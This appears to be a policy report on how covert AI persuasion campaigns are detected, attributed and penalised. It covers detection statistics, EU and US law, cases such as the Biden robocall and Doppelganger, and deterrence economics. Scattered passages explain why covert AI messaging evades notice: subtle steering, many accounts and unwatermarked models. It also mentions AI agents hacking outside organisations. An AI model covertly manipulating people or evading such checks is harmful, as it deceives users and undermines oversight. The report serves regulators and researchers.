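A covert persuader that sends many messages can be likely to get flagged at least once, even if each message rarely is. If each message has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and readers judge each message independently, the chance that nobody flags any of 1,000 messages is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one flag is therefore about 63%.

| Chance of a flag per message | 100 messages | 1,000 messages | 10,000 messages |
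|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the true flag rate were 0.1%, a campaign as large as the Zurich one would have an 83% chance of being flagged at least once. The Zurich campaign's lack of flags would then have been somewhat lucky, but about one such campaign in six would go unflagged.

Sending more messages therefore makes a flag more likely, which is the best argument that large covert campaigns cannot stay hidden forever. But a flag is only one reader's suspicion about one message. If we use invented figures of 40% for linking and 20% for tracing, a 63% chance of a flag leaves a 5% chance that anyone names the operator. Operators can also limit the damage from each flag by spreading messages over many accounts.

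Readers' chances of detecting the AI are probably not independent here either. The 1,532 archived comments appeared in 1,515 different discussions, so hardly any reader could compare two of them. If the comments read naturally to one person, they probably read naturally to the next, so a thousand readers raise the chance of detection by less than the formula assumes.

### How well people recognise AI

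Tests of human judgement mostly suggest that the flag rate is low. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on whether a person or a machine had written a news text. Participants could not reliably tell the difference for any of the six AI models tested, including small ones that anyone can run on their own hardware. Their accuracy also dropped after about 30 texts, a problem for moderators who check posts all day. Self-described experts in the subject did better. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that people tend to classify fake product reviews as real, and that AI models asked to judge them do so even more often.

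Unlike forum users, these participants were warned that some of the texts came from a machine. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on a live platform. It uses data from a five-day experiment on an artificial social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots promoted four political messages, such as support for a wealth tax, and their software had learned by trial and error to gain influence while avoiding an automatic detector. Each day the human participants reported accounts they suspected, with a bonus for accurate reports.

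Thirty-eight of the 80 bots went unreported, even though participants were offered a bonus. Participants reported 77 accounts, 35 of which belonged to real people. They did not improve with practice, though they never found out whether their reports were right. Participants with a master's degree did far worse than those without one, possibly because they were looking for the clumsy bots of the past. The sample was small and mostly young and male, with only 86 of the 225 people taking an active part.

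An account with one report was a bot 47% of the time, compared with 63% for two reports and 86% for four. A careful moderator would therefore want to wait for several reports before acting, but waiting gives up much of the extra chance of detection that comes with a larger campaign. At a flag rate of 0.1%, a campaign of 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag but only a 2% chance of at least four, and all four would have to be on the same account.

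In a private conversation with a chatbot, there is no crowd to notice manipulation. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only about 15% of people noticed the hidden steering, and only 22.3% noticed when the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books. When people in the hidden condition did notice, 68% of the books they named were sponsored. This suggests that detection failed mainly because most people didn't notice the steering, rather than because they couldn't tell which books were sponsored.

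Even that 15% probably overstates how many people detect hidden persuasion. The published scores imply that about 10% to 12% of shoppers also reported steering when the shop simply put sponsored books first and described them neutrally. A regulator counting complaints would see only slightly more of them about a chatbot that secretly argued for its sponsor than about one that did not.

### Staying hidden costs the operator something

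An operator can make his messages harder to spot by making them milder, but he then gains less. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much less. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters spend a month getting used to it. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It did so only when the conversation offered a natural opening and at most once per session, and software deleted many of the remarks that seemed forced.

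After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of the users in the secret-persuasion group. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Secret persuasion moved an estimated 1% of people to the chatbot's side on a question about a monthly payment of $1,500, a result that could be due to chance. A single open conversation on the same subject moved 21%.

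Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wants to change many minds would have to do it openly and risk a backlash. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and steering like that is easy to notice. The shopping experiment also supports their conclusion, since hiding the sales pitch cut its effect by a third.

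This is good evidence about assistants that people use for everyday tasks, but rather poor evidence about forums. Every post on r/ChangeMyView asked for counter-arguments, so the Zurich accounts could argue forcefully without seeming out of place. The chatbot experiment also covered only one policy, and its participants were paid to use the chatbot. Still, an operator who never raises suspicion probably gives up much of the persuasive effect measured in laboratory studies, at least where people have not come to argue.

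### How well software recognises AI

Most detection programs give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The developer sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags only a small share of human texts, such as 1%, but that share depends on the kind of text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that the scores of human-written texts vary more when the texts are short, so a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) can wrongly flag far more passages of 20 tokens. With some detectors, the average score also shifts for short texts, so the program raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI text.

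Detectors can perform very poorly on short social media posts. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested them on posts about disasters. One detector, designed for social media, flagged 39.0% of the AI-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Another wrongly flagged only 1.4% of human posts but caught just 1.8% of the AI ones. The AI model Llama, used as a detector, flagged human posts more often than AI posts, 19.2% against 13.3%.

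Detection software has a better chance with longer texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two leading commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, which are almost certainly human. Both had very low false-positive rates, though GPTZero's rose tenfold when the researchers also counted essays labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing and accepted less confident verdicts. Other research has found that detectors seldom miss text written entirely by AI. Half of the archived Zurich comments were between 200 and 256 words long, which is long enough for good detectors to have a fair chance, so a moderator who had run one on the forum might well have caught some of them. A one-line reply or a product rating contains much less text for the software to analyze.

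Detecting AI writing is also only partly useful to investigators, because many people use AI openly or harmlessly, for example to correct their English. *How Short Is Too Short?* notes that detectors are known to flag the writing of non-native speakers as machine-generated. Investigators would rather know whether a text is meant to persuade. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models to find the persuasive texts among about 65,000 in six languages. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of persuasive texts found with the share of flags that were right. In English, AI-written texts that persuaded openly were about 10% easier to find than human ones. When an AI model had rewritten a text to make its persuasion subtler, the score fell by 20%. Such software is therefore most useful against operators who are not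 trying to hide.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that one comment in 100 on a forum is covert persuasion, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 comments, it would flag 80 of the 100 covert ones and 99 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of its 179 flags, about 45%, would be right.

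On r/ChangeMyView, the share of covert AI comments was far below one in 100. With 15 AI comments among 7,000 a day, the same detector would flag 12 of them and about 70 honest ones, so roughly 15% of its flags would be right. The social-media detector in *CrisisFake* would flag more than a third of the forum's comments every day, nearly all of them wrongly.

Published tests can hide this problem because they usually contain about as many fakes as real examples. In the comparison of bot detectors by La Gatta and colleagues, one program labelled every account a bot and was still right 51% of the time, so about half the accounts must have been bots. The same program would be useless on a real platform.

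A platform can reduce the false alarms by judging whole accounts instead of single comments. With the detector in the example, a covert account with 100 comments would collect about 80 flags, and an honest one about one. But this works only if the detector's errors are random, and they often aren't. Someone whose style resembles a machine's will trigger the detector repeatedly.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time and harm honest users who are wrongly banned. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people can use false accusations of being a bot to discredit opponents. Platforms therefore have good reason to set a high threshold for flagging accounts, even if some covert accounts get through. A regulator who has to prove a case in court has even more reason to be cautious.

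### From a suspicious account to a named operator

Investigators usually link accounts by finding that they behave too much alike to be independent, such as by posting the same text at the same time. According to Schroeder and colleagues, AI-run accounts can escape this test because each can write in its own style and post on its own schedule. They expect a continuing arms race in which detection can make campaigns more expensive but never stop all of them.

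The Zurich comments still shared some features. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93% of the archived comments disagreed with or corrected the person they answered, 75% cited outside sources, and 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. They also relied more on authority and were more combative than human replies on the forum. But Jaidka and Ahmed already had a complete list of the accounts. Without one, an investigator would have to find 13 accounts among millions of users before seeing what they had in common, and many human users are also combative and often cite sources.

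Tracing the operator is even harder, because messages seldom reveal who sent them. Investigators need other evidence, such as payment records, login records or a witness, and much of it is held by companies that have no duty to search it. Even when the operator is obvious, as with a company's own chatbot, someone has to prove that the bias was deliberate. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly audit such a system without access to its instructions and logs.

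No experiment has measured how often bots can be traced to their operators, since the researchers who plant the bots already know who runs them. Investigators did identify the operators in some robocall and foreign influence cases. The Zurich accounts are a discouraging example, because Reddit caught 21 of them and, over the following months, apparently never learned who ran them.

Whether the law can reach an operator then depends mostly on who the operator is. The Zurich team was harder to reach than a local company but easier than a foreign state. Its members worked for a public university with an ethics committee that could warn them, but Reddit, an American company, would have had to pursue them across borders.

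### Why nobody knows the true rate

A detection rate is the number of campaigns caught divided by the number that took place, and nobody knows how many took place. La Gatta and colleagues cite a count of at least 53 covert influence campaigns in 24 countries between 2013 and 2018. That count is consistent with a total of 60 campaigns or 6,000. A rise in the number of exposed campaigns could mean either better detection or more campaigns.

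The campaigns that come to light are also a poor sample of the rest. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two people read answers to an online survey and were fairly good at identifying those generated with AI. The study attributes this mainly to participants not trying to evade detection. Someone who judged all AI users by the ones caught would think them careless and easy to spot. Known influence operations probably give the same misleading impression of covert campaigns.

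Researchers can estimate how much AI text there is without identifying individual authors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does this for web pages from 2019 to 2026 by measuring how often its detectors err and correcting the totals. In the example of the 10,000 comments, the detector flags 1.79% of them. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate and dividing by 79% (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) gives the true share of 1%. But if the real false-alarm rate were 2%, the same calculation would give a share below zero, so the method is unreliable when AI text is rare. It also counts all AI text, most of which has nothing to do with covert persuasion.

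Another way to estimate the number of covert campaigns is a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a platform finds 100 campaigns and outside researchers, working separately, find 60, with 15 on both lists. The researchers found 15% of the campaigns on the platform's list. If they found the same share of all campaigns, the total would be 400. This calculation assumes that every campaign is equally easy to find. The most skilful operators are likely to escape both searches, so the true total would be higher than 400 and the true detection rate lower than the estimate.

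## What penalties exist, and what happened to those who were caught?

The law allows penalties in the millions for operators who are caught. By December 2026 the European Union could fine companies for manipulative AI and for hiding the use of AI, and American authorities had used telephone, election and sanctions law against people behind AI-made campaigns. Investigators have identified people and firms behind several of these campaigns, but very few of those identified have paid anything.

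### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act carries the heaviest fines. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, starting with harmful manipulation and deception. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025.

The manipulation ban covers both suppliers and users of AI systems, and it has four conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must materially distort someone's behaviour, or be intended to, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause somebody significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

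The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues illustrates how much this demands of a regulator. The chatbot that concealed its sales pitch led about 14 more shoppers in 100 to a sponsored book than the one that only listed such books first, but nobody could identify which shoppers it had swayed. Even a regulator who had read every conversation could not meet the last condition, because buying a book does no significant harm. Steering people into ruinous loans would probably meet it, but it is much less clear whether changing a vote does.

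artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a copy of the Act's penalty rules, gives the maximum fine for a prohibited practice as €35 million, with an alternative limit for companies based on their worldwide annual turnover. That limit is 7%. Breaching the Act's transparency duties costs at most €15 million or 3%. As Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. Since this year, "small mid-caps", which have outgrown the small-company definition but have fewer than 750 staff, also get the lower figure for transparency breaches, though not for prohibited practices. The maximum therefore varies enormously with the size of the operator.

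| Operator | Annual turnover | Maximum for manipulation | Maximum for breaching transparency duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-person marketing business | €200,000 | €14,000 | €6,000 |
| Medium-sized company | €20 million | €1.4 million | €600,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €150 million | €35 million | €4.5 million |
| Large company | €10 billion | €700 million | €300 million |

A marketer with a thousand fake accounts falls in the first row of the table. At the prices found in the Cambridge study, he would earn €14,000 from selling 280,000 fake comments. The €35 million maximum fine is mainly a threat to large companies.

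### The duty to disclose AI

The transparency duties don't require proof of harm, so they suit covert persuasion better than the ban does. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes the rules in force since August. AI systems must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content must carry a signal such as a watermark. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, organisations that use AI built by others must clearly label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rules also bind companies outside the EU that offer AI systems there.

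A network of AI accounts posing as local voters would probably break several of these rules. The restaurant tip from a virtual romantic partner might break none, because the user knows he is talking to a machine, and these duties concern the AI and not the sponsor. Other EU laws on advertising cover hidden sponsorship and have their own authorities and penalties.

According to 高, more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed the EU's code of practice on labelling AI content. But an operator who runs a freely downloadable model on their own graphics chips can leave out the watermark, and text without one looks just like text a person wrote.

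### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), leaves the manipulation ban unchanged but adds a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. On 2 December, the day the new ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It could act within hours because these apps, unlike covert persuasion campaigns, advertise what they do and sit in public app stores.

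Some of the changes give companies more time. AI systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also notes that the rules for "high-risk" AI will apply only from December 2027. That category includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so their makers have until then to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

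The amendments matter most for enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of two groups of systems: those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to preserve data and demand access to an AI system. A company that refuses can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does not comply. These powers would help in investigating a chatbot that secretly favours a sponsor, because the evidence would be in its instructions and logs.

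The Office must publish its decisions and name the companies, so a well-known firm that broke the rules would lose some of its reputation as well as money. But the Office can close a case without a fine if the company makes binding promises to comply. It also cannot impose a fine more than five years after a breach ends, so a company whose campaign stays hidden for that long cannot be fined.

The Office has no such power over a marketer who runs fake accounts on a model that somebody else built. National authorities supervise these operators, who are the hardest to find, and many of those authorities were slow to prepare. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for AI supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

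### No fine for manipulation so far

No authority had announced a fine for AI manipulation by early December 2026, 22 months after the ban took effect and 16 months after fines became possible. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what has changed since. National officials compared their experiences with the prohibited practices at a meeting on 18 November, but he mentions no manipulation case.

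Companies may be obeying the ban, authorities may be slow, or nobody may have noticed the breaches. The hacking affair makes the last explanation plausible. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one break-in from a company's blog post. Hacking victims have a strong interest in finding the culprit. If regulators depended on a confession in a hacking case, they are even more likely to need one when the victims don't know that anything happened.

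### American rules

The United States has no general ban on AI manipulation, so authorities rely on narrower laws. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the act. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. Another federal law forbids callers from displaying a false phone number to defraud or harm someone.

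Since 2019, California law has forbidden using a bot to mislead people online about whether it is a bot, if the aim is to sell them something or influence their vote. Civil penalties under the state's law on unfair business practices run up to $2,500 per violation. A bot that is disclosed as a bot can argue for anyone, and the law doesn't require its sponsor to be named.

Many states also restrict deepfakes in elections. Texas passed one of the first such laws in 2019. Anyone who makes a deepfake video to influence an election and publishes it within 30 days of the vote risks up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. These laws can conflict with constitutional free speech protections, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes. Late that year, Insurance Journal reported that President Trump was considering pressuring states to stop regulating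 AI, and that attorneys general from 36 states had written to Congress to defend their laws.

Economic sanctions are the main penalty for operators abroad. The US Treasury can put a person or organisation on a public list, which freezes any property they have in the United States and forbids Americans to do business with them. It can do this without winning a trial, which is one of the hardest steps in punishing covert persuasion. Sanctions have little effect on someone with no American property or customers.

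### Steve Kramer and the fake Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like Joe Biden's. It suggested that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI.

Identifying Kramer took about five weeks, which is fast compared with most covert campaigns. People noticed the calls at once because a president seemed to be telling his own supporters to stay at home. Each call left a record with a telephone company, and state investigators traced the calls back through these records. In February the magician told NBC News who had hired him, and Kramer then admitted it. Investigators have none of these leads when an AI account argues politely on a forum.

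New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and he could have gone to prison for decades, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. He did not deny arranging the calls. According to Insurance Journal, he argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The state had held it in defiance of the Democratic National Committee, and Biden's name was not on the ballot. He also called the stunt his "one good deed this year" and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

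The FCC had already fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, 40,000 times what he paid for the recording. The fine was for faking the caller's number, not for using an AI voice. He refused to pay. The FCC can't collect an unpaid fine itself, so the Justice Department has to sue to recover it.

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, also sued Kramer. He never responded, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing nationwide. He said he would not pay this either, because a jury had acquitted him.

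Still, he spent about a year facing a possible prison sentence, and a court could punish him for defying its order if he makes similar calls again. Nagin similarly says that arrest does harm even when no conviction follows. Another consultant with a business to protect might well fear that year of prosecution more than the fine.

Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, had given them the highest level of trust in the system that American carriers use to verify callers' numbers. The FCC first proposed a $2 million fine. In August 2024, seven months after the calls, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully. A telephone company needs its regulator's goodwill to stay in business, so Lingo could hardly have ignored the FCC as Kramer did.

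The two FCC penalties and the civil judgment total $7,022,500. Kramer owes 86% of that and has refused to pay any of it. Lingo, which neither wrote nor ordered the message, agreed to pay the remaining $1 million.

### Doppelganger

Kramer lived in the country that sought to punish him, but the firms behind Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began in 2022, are in Moscow. They publish fake articles on copies of well-known news sites, such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*, and attract readers with bots and advertisements. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that people linked to the campaign had used its models to write comments in several languages.

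Attribution was not the obstacle here either, since Meta, the owner of Facebook, had publicly named two firms, the Social Design Agency and Structura, by December 2022. The EU sanctioned both in July 2023, and the US Treasury sanctioned them and their founders in March 2024. In September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 domains that the campaign was using. The earlier sanctions helped because they had made it illegal for American companies to sell the firms services such as domain names.

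The campaign continued. Registering a new domain usually costs about ten dollars a year, so the seizure took property worth a few hundred dollars, plus whatever work had gone into the sites. In January 2025 the research groups Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics reported that the Social Design Agency had placed more than 8,000 political advertisements on Facebook after the EU sanctioned it, earning Meta about $338,000. Other researchers found Doppelganger accounts spreading fake news articles before the German election of February 2025.

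Being caught may have helped the Social Design Agency. In 2024 journalists obtained a large collection of the firm's internal documents. Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, described them in *Foreign Affairs* and concluded that the firm had shown its Kremlin paymasters the alarmed Western coverage as proof that it was effective. A contractor selling influence to a government needs evidence of impact, and a US Justice Department announcement is better evidence than anything the contractor could write about itself.

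Sanctions still complicate payments and travel for the people on the list, and they give other companies a reason to refuse to deal with them. But for a firm with a state client, these burdens are an ordinary part of doing business, much as a fine can become the price of breaking a rule.

### The 2026 midterms

In 2024 Storm-1516, another Russian group, spread a false accusation of sexual abuse against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. On 31 December, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow. It accused the centre of working for Russian military intelligence, using AI to produce disinformation and manipulating a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. Viginum, France's agency against foreign disinformation, linked the centre to Storm-1516 in 2025.

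On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, the group did almost the same thing again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it on its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516. By the next morning, despite the suspension, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.

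Russia was running other campaigns before the vote. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) describes fake videos that carried the logos of *The New York Times* and ABC News and claimed that celebrities had taken money to support Democrats. Investigators attributed accounts behind such videos to a Russian operation called Matryoshka. The videos' view counts showed signs of being inflated.

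The only penalty against an operator in either source on these campaigns is a suspended X account. Texas's deepfake law appears to cover the Talarico video, which came out two weeks before election day, but a prosecutor would need a defendant who could be brought to court. Sanctions may still follow, though only after the vote. The Treasury took eight weeks to impose them after the 2024 election, and only a few weeks have passed since this one.

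The group had been quiet in American politics before October, but it had spent much of the time since 2024 on European elections, so it seems to have moved its work there rather than been deterred. American enforcement had also weakened. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and told prosecutors to bring criminal charges over undeclared work for foreign governments only in cases resembling traditional espionage.

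These campaigns were easier to detect but harder to punish than the Zurich experiment, whose operators stayed hidden until they confessed but could then be reprimanded. Researchers recognised Storm-1516's work within days, partly because the group repeats itself, but the worst penalty it faced was losing an account.

### Who ends up paying

In each of these cases, the authorities knew, or had good reason to think they knew, who was responsible. The outcome depended mainly on what the offender stood to lose and whether a court or regulator could take it. Kramer had a legal defence that persuaded a jury, and he has so far resisted the fine. The Russian firms had no reason to turn up. Lingo had customers and revenue to lose, and it needed to stay on good terms with its regulator.

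This suggests correcting the illustration that gave a regulator even odds of taking up a case, of winning it and of collecting the fine. The chance of collecting a fine from an operator in Moscow is close to zero, so the overall chance of a sanction is too, however good the detection. For a company running its own biased chatbot, the odds are probably better than even once a regulator has the evidence. If the regulator pursued half of such cases, won or settled 80% of those and collected 95% of the fines, the company's chance of a sanction would rise from 0.64% to about 1.9%. That is still low because most breaches would never reach the regulator.

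The evidence here that companies pay is thin, though. It consists of one settlement by a carrier that had broken rules on verifying calls, and such violations are much easier to prove than manipulation. A large AI company accused of manipulating its users would have far more money at stake than Lingo and would probably fight the case for years. Until an authority brings such a case, nobody knows whether it could prove the four conditions of the European ban against a serious defence.

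Kramer was acquitted, and his $6 million fine is unpaid. The public may remember the fine as a warning, but a political consultant thinking of copying him has reason to look up how the case ended.

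## Can a larger fine make up for a small chance of being caught?

In principle, a larger fine can make up for a small chance of being caught. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing €1 billion costs as much on average as a certain loss of €1 million, and a parliament can raise a fine far more easily than investigators can find more covert campaigns. Economists have worked out this argument in detail, along with the conditions under which it fails, and most of those conditions apply to covert persuasion when detection is close to zero.

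### The expected penalty

The simplest version of the model assumes a risk-neutral operator, who cares only about the average outcome. To him, a certain €1,000 fine is equivalent to a 1% chance of a €100,000 fine. If he gains *g* from the campaign and is fined *f* with probability *p*, his average fine is *pf*. He goes ahead only if *g* is larger than *pf*, as the law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell set out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005). The fine therefore has to exceed *g*/*p* to deter him.

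Suppose a campaign is worth *g* = €1 million to its operator. To deter it, the fine must exceed €10 million if the chance *p* of a sanction is 10%, €100 million if it is 1%, and €1 billion if it is 0.1%. Confiscating the gain as well hardly changes this. The fine must then exceed *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is €9 million at a 10% chance and €999 million at 0.1%.

Lawmakers seldom know what an offender stands to gain, so economists usually start from the harm the offender does. The standard formula for the best fine is *h*/*p*, where *h* is the harm and *p* is the probability of detection. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection. The fine should be $4,000, because the offender then expects to pay $1,000 and will go ahead only if the gain is more than that.

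The formula suits a polluting factory better than a campaign of deception. Society might accept some pollution if the gain from the factory's products is large enough, but few people would count a fraudster's profit as a benefit at all. Polinsky and Shavell accept that where such gains should not count, society would want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. The fine for covert persuasion should therefore be based on the harm or the gain, whichever is larger. The harm from covert persuasion is also much harder to value in money than the harm from polluting a river, particularly when the campaign is about an election.

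The probability in the formula has to cover every step from notice to collection. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, show how to calculate the fine when the state also spends money on investigations. They divide each cost by the chance, at the time it arises, that the offender will eventually pay. Suppose that a campaign does €1 million of harm, that 1% of such campaigns lead to an investigation costing €200,000, and that half of the investigations end in a fine. Dividing the harm by 0.5% gives €200 million, and dividing the investigation cost by 50% adds only €400,000. When detection is rare, nearly all of the fine makes up for campaigns that were never fined.

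### Becker's case for rare and enormous fines

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 paper, asked what a government should do if it can choose both the probability of detection and the fine. Catching people takes police, judges and juries, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders are risk-neutral, the government can save money without losing deterrence by cutting the probability and raising the fine in proportion. For example, a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance. The same step can be repeated, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy would set the probability "arbitrarily close to zero" and make the fine enormous.

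In *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, Kaplow (1989) describes the extreme case: if fines had no upper limit, a tiny chance of being caught could deter everyone at negligible cost. Kaplow calls this case unrealistic, and Becker also had reservations about the policy. But the argument is attractive for covert persuasion, where the chance of being caught is tiny whether or not a government wants to save money.

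Jeremy Bentham made this argument before Becker, writing that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker thought this was correct only when the chance of punishment is fixed. He argued that if the state can change that chance, more harmful offences should carry both a higher chance of punishment and a heavier penalty. He also noted that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture, and suggested that political pressure to limit spending on policing could explain this.

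Modern governments set fines far below what the model recommends. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995, and the usual penalty for wrongly underpaying was 20% of the missing tax. Someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay back about two cents. At that audit rate, the penalty would have to be nearly 58 times the unpaid tax to raise the expected payment to a dollar. They conclude that fines in many fields are too low, which is probably true, but governments also have good reasons not to multiply them by hundreds.

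### Fines that nobody can collect

A fine can take no more than the offender has. If *h*/*p* exceeds his wealth, the best available fine is everything he owns, and it deters too little. A marketer with €50,000 would lose the same amount to a €1 million fine as to a €1 billion one. With a 0.1% chance of a sanction, either fine costs him €50 on average.

Legal ceilings have the same effect. To deter a risk-neutral operator, the probability of a sanction must be higher than the gain divided by the largest possible fine. Under the AI Act's basic ceiling of €35 million for manipulation, a campaign worth €1 million can be deterred only if that probability is above about 2.9%.

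People also resist large fines harder than small ones, for example by moving assets to relatives or abroad. Polinsky and Shavell's 1990 paper shows that the best fine is lower when the cost of imposing it rises with its size. Authorities can audit anyone who claims to be unable to pay and fine them again for lying, but the second fine is no easier to collect if the money is already out of reach.

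When an offender cannot pay a large enough fine, the usual answer is to add prison. Polinsky and Shavell recommend first fining offenders as much as they can pay, because prisons are expensive, and then adding a prison term if the harm justifies it. They think this explains why theft and robbery lead to prison, since the people who commit these crimes tend to own very little. The threat of prison would help deter a domestic marketer, but only up to a point, because Nagin's evidence suggests that extra years on a long sentence deter very little.

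Another response is to fine a party with more money. If the law fines only a contractor who can't pay the full fine, he and the company that hired him together escape part of the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell would make the company pay the rest. For covert persuasion, this requires better attribution, because enforcers would have to trace the money from the fake accounts to the sponsor.

A third possibility is to punish the risky act without waiting for harm. In their example, a substandard storage tank has a 10% chance of a leak that would do $10 million of damage. Fining the owner $1 million for using the tank deters as much as fining the owner $10 million after a leak, and more owners can afford the smaller fine. A penalty for hiding the use of AI works like the fine for using the tank, while a ban that applies only to significant harm is closer to the fine for a leak.

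### Punishing the wrong people

A threat works only if obeying the law makes a person safer. If the authorities sometimes punish honest people, the deterrent is the difference between the expected penalty for the guilty and the expected penalty for the innocent. In the model, *p* is the chance that investigators examine someone, guilty or not. They then make two kinds of error. They clear a guilty person with probability ε<sub>A</sub> and punish an innocent one with probability ε<sub>C</sub>. The guilty person expects to pay *p*(1 − ε<sub>A</sub>)*f* and the innocent one *p*ε<sub>C</sub>*f*. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for breaking the law:

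*g* > (1 − ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>C</sub>)*pf*

Wrongly clearing the guilty and wrongly punishing the innocent weaken deterrence equally. If courts cleared 30% of the guilty and punished 10% of the innocent, the threat of a fine would be 40% weaker. With a 10% chance of investigation, deterring the €1 million campaign would then take a fine of about €16.7 million instead of €10 million. The economist George Stigler argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because they have less to lose by committing one.

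The problem grows as the chance of detection falls. Suppose there are 1,000 covert operators and 100,000 honest businesses that also use AI to write to customers, and authorities mistakenly fine 0.01% of the honest ones.

| Chance of a fine for a covert operator | Operators fined | Honest businesses fined | Fine needed to deter a €1 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | €10.01 million |
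| 1% | 10 | 10 | €101 million |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | €1.11 billion |

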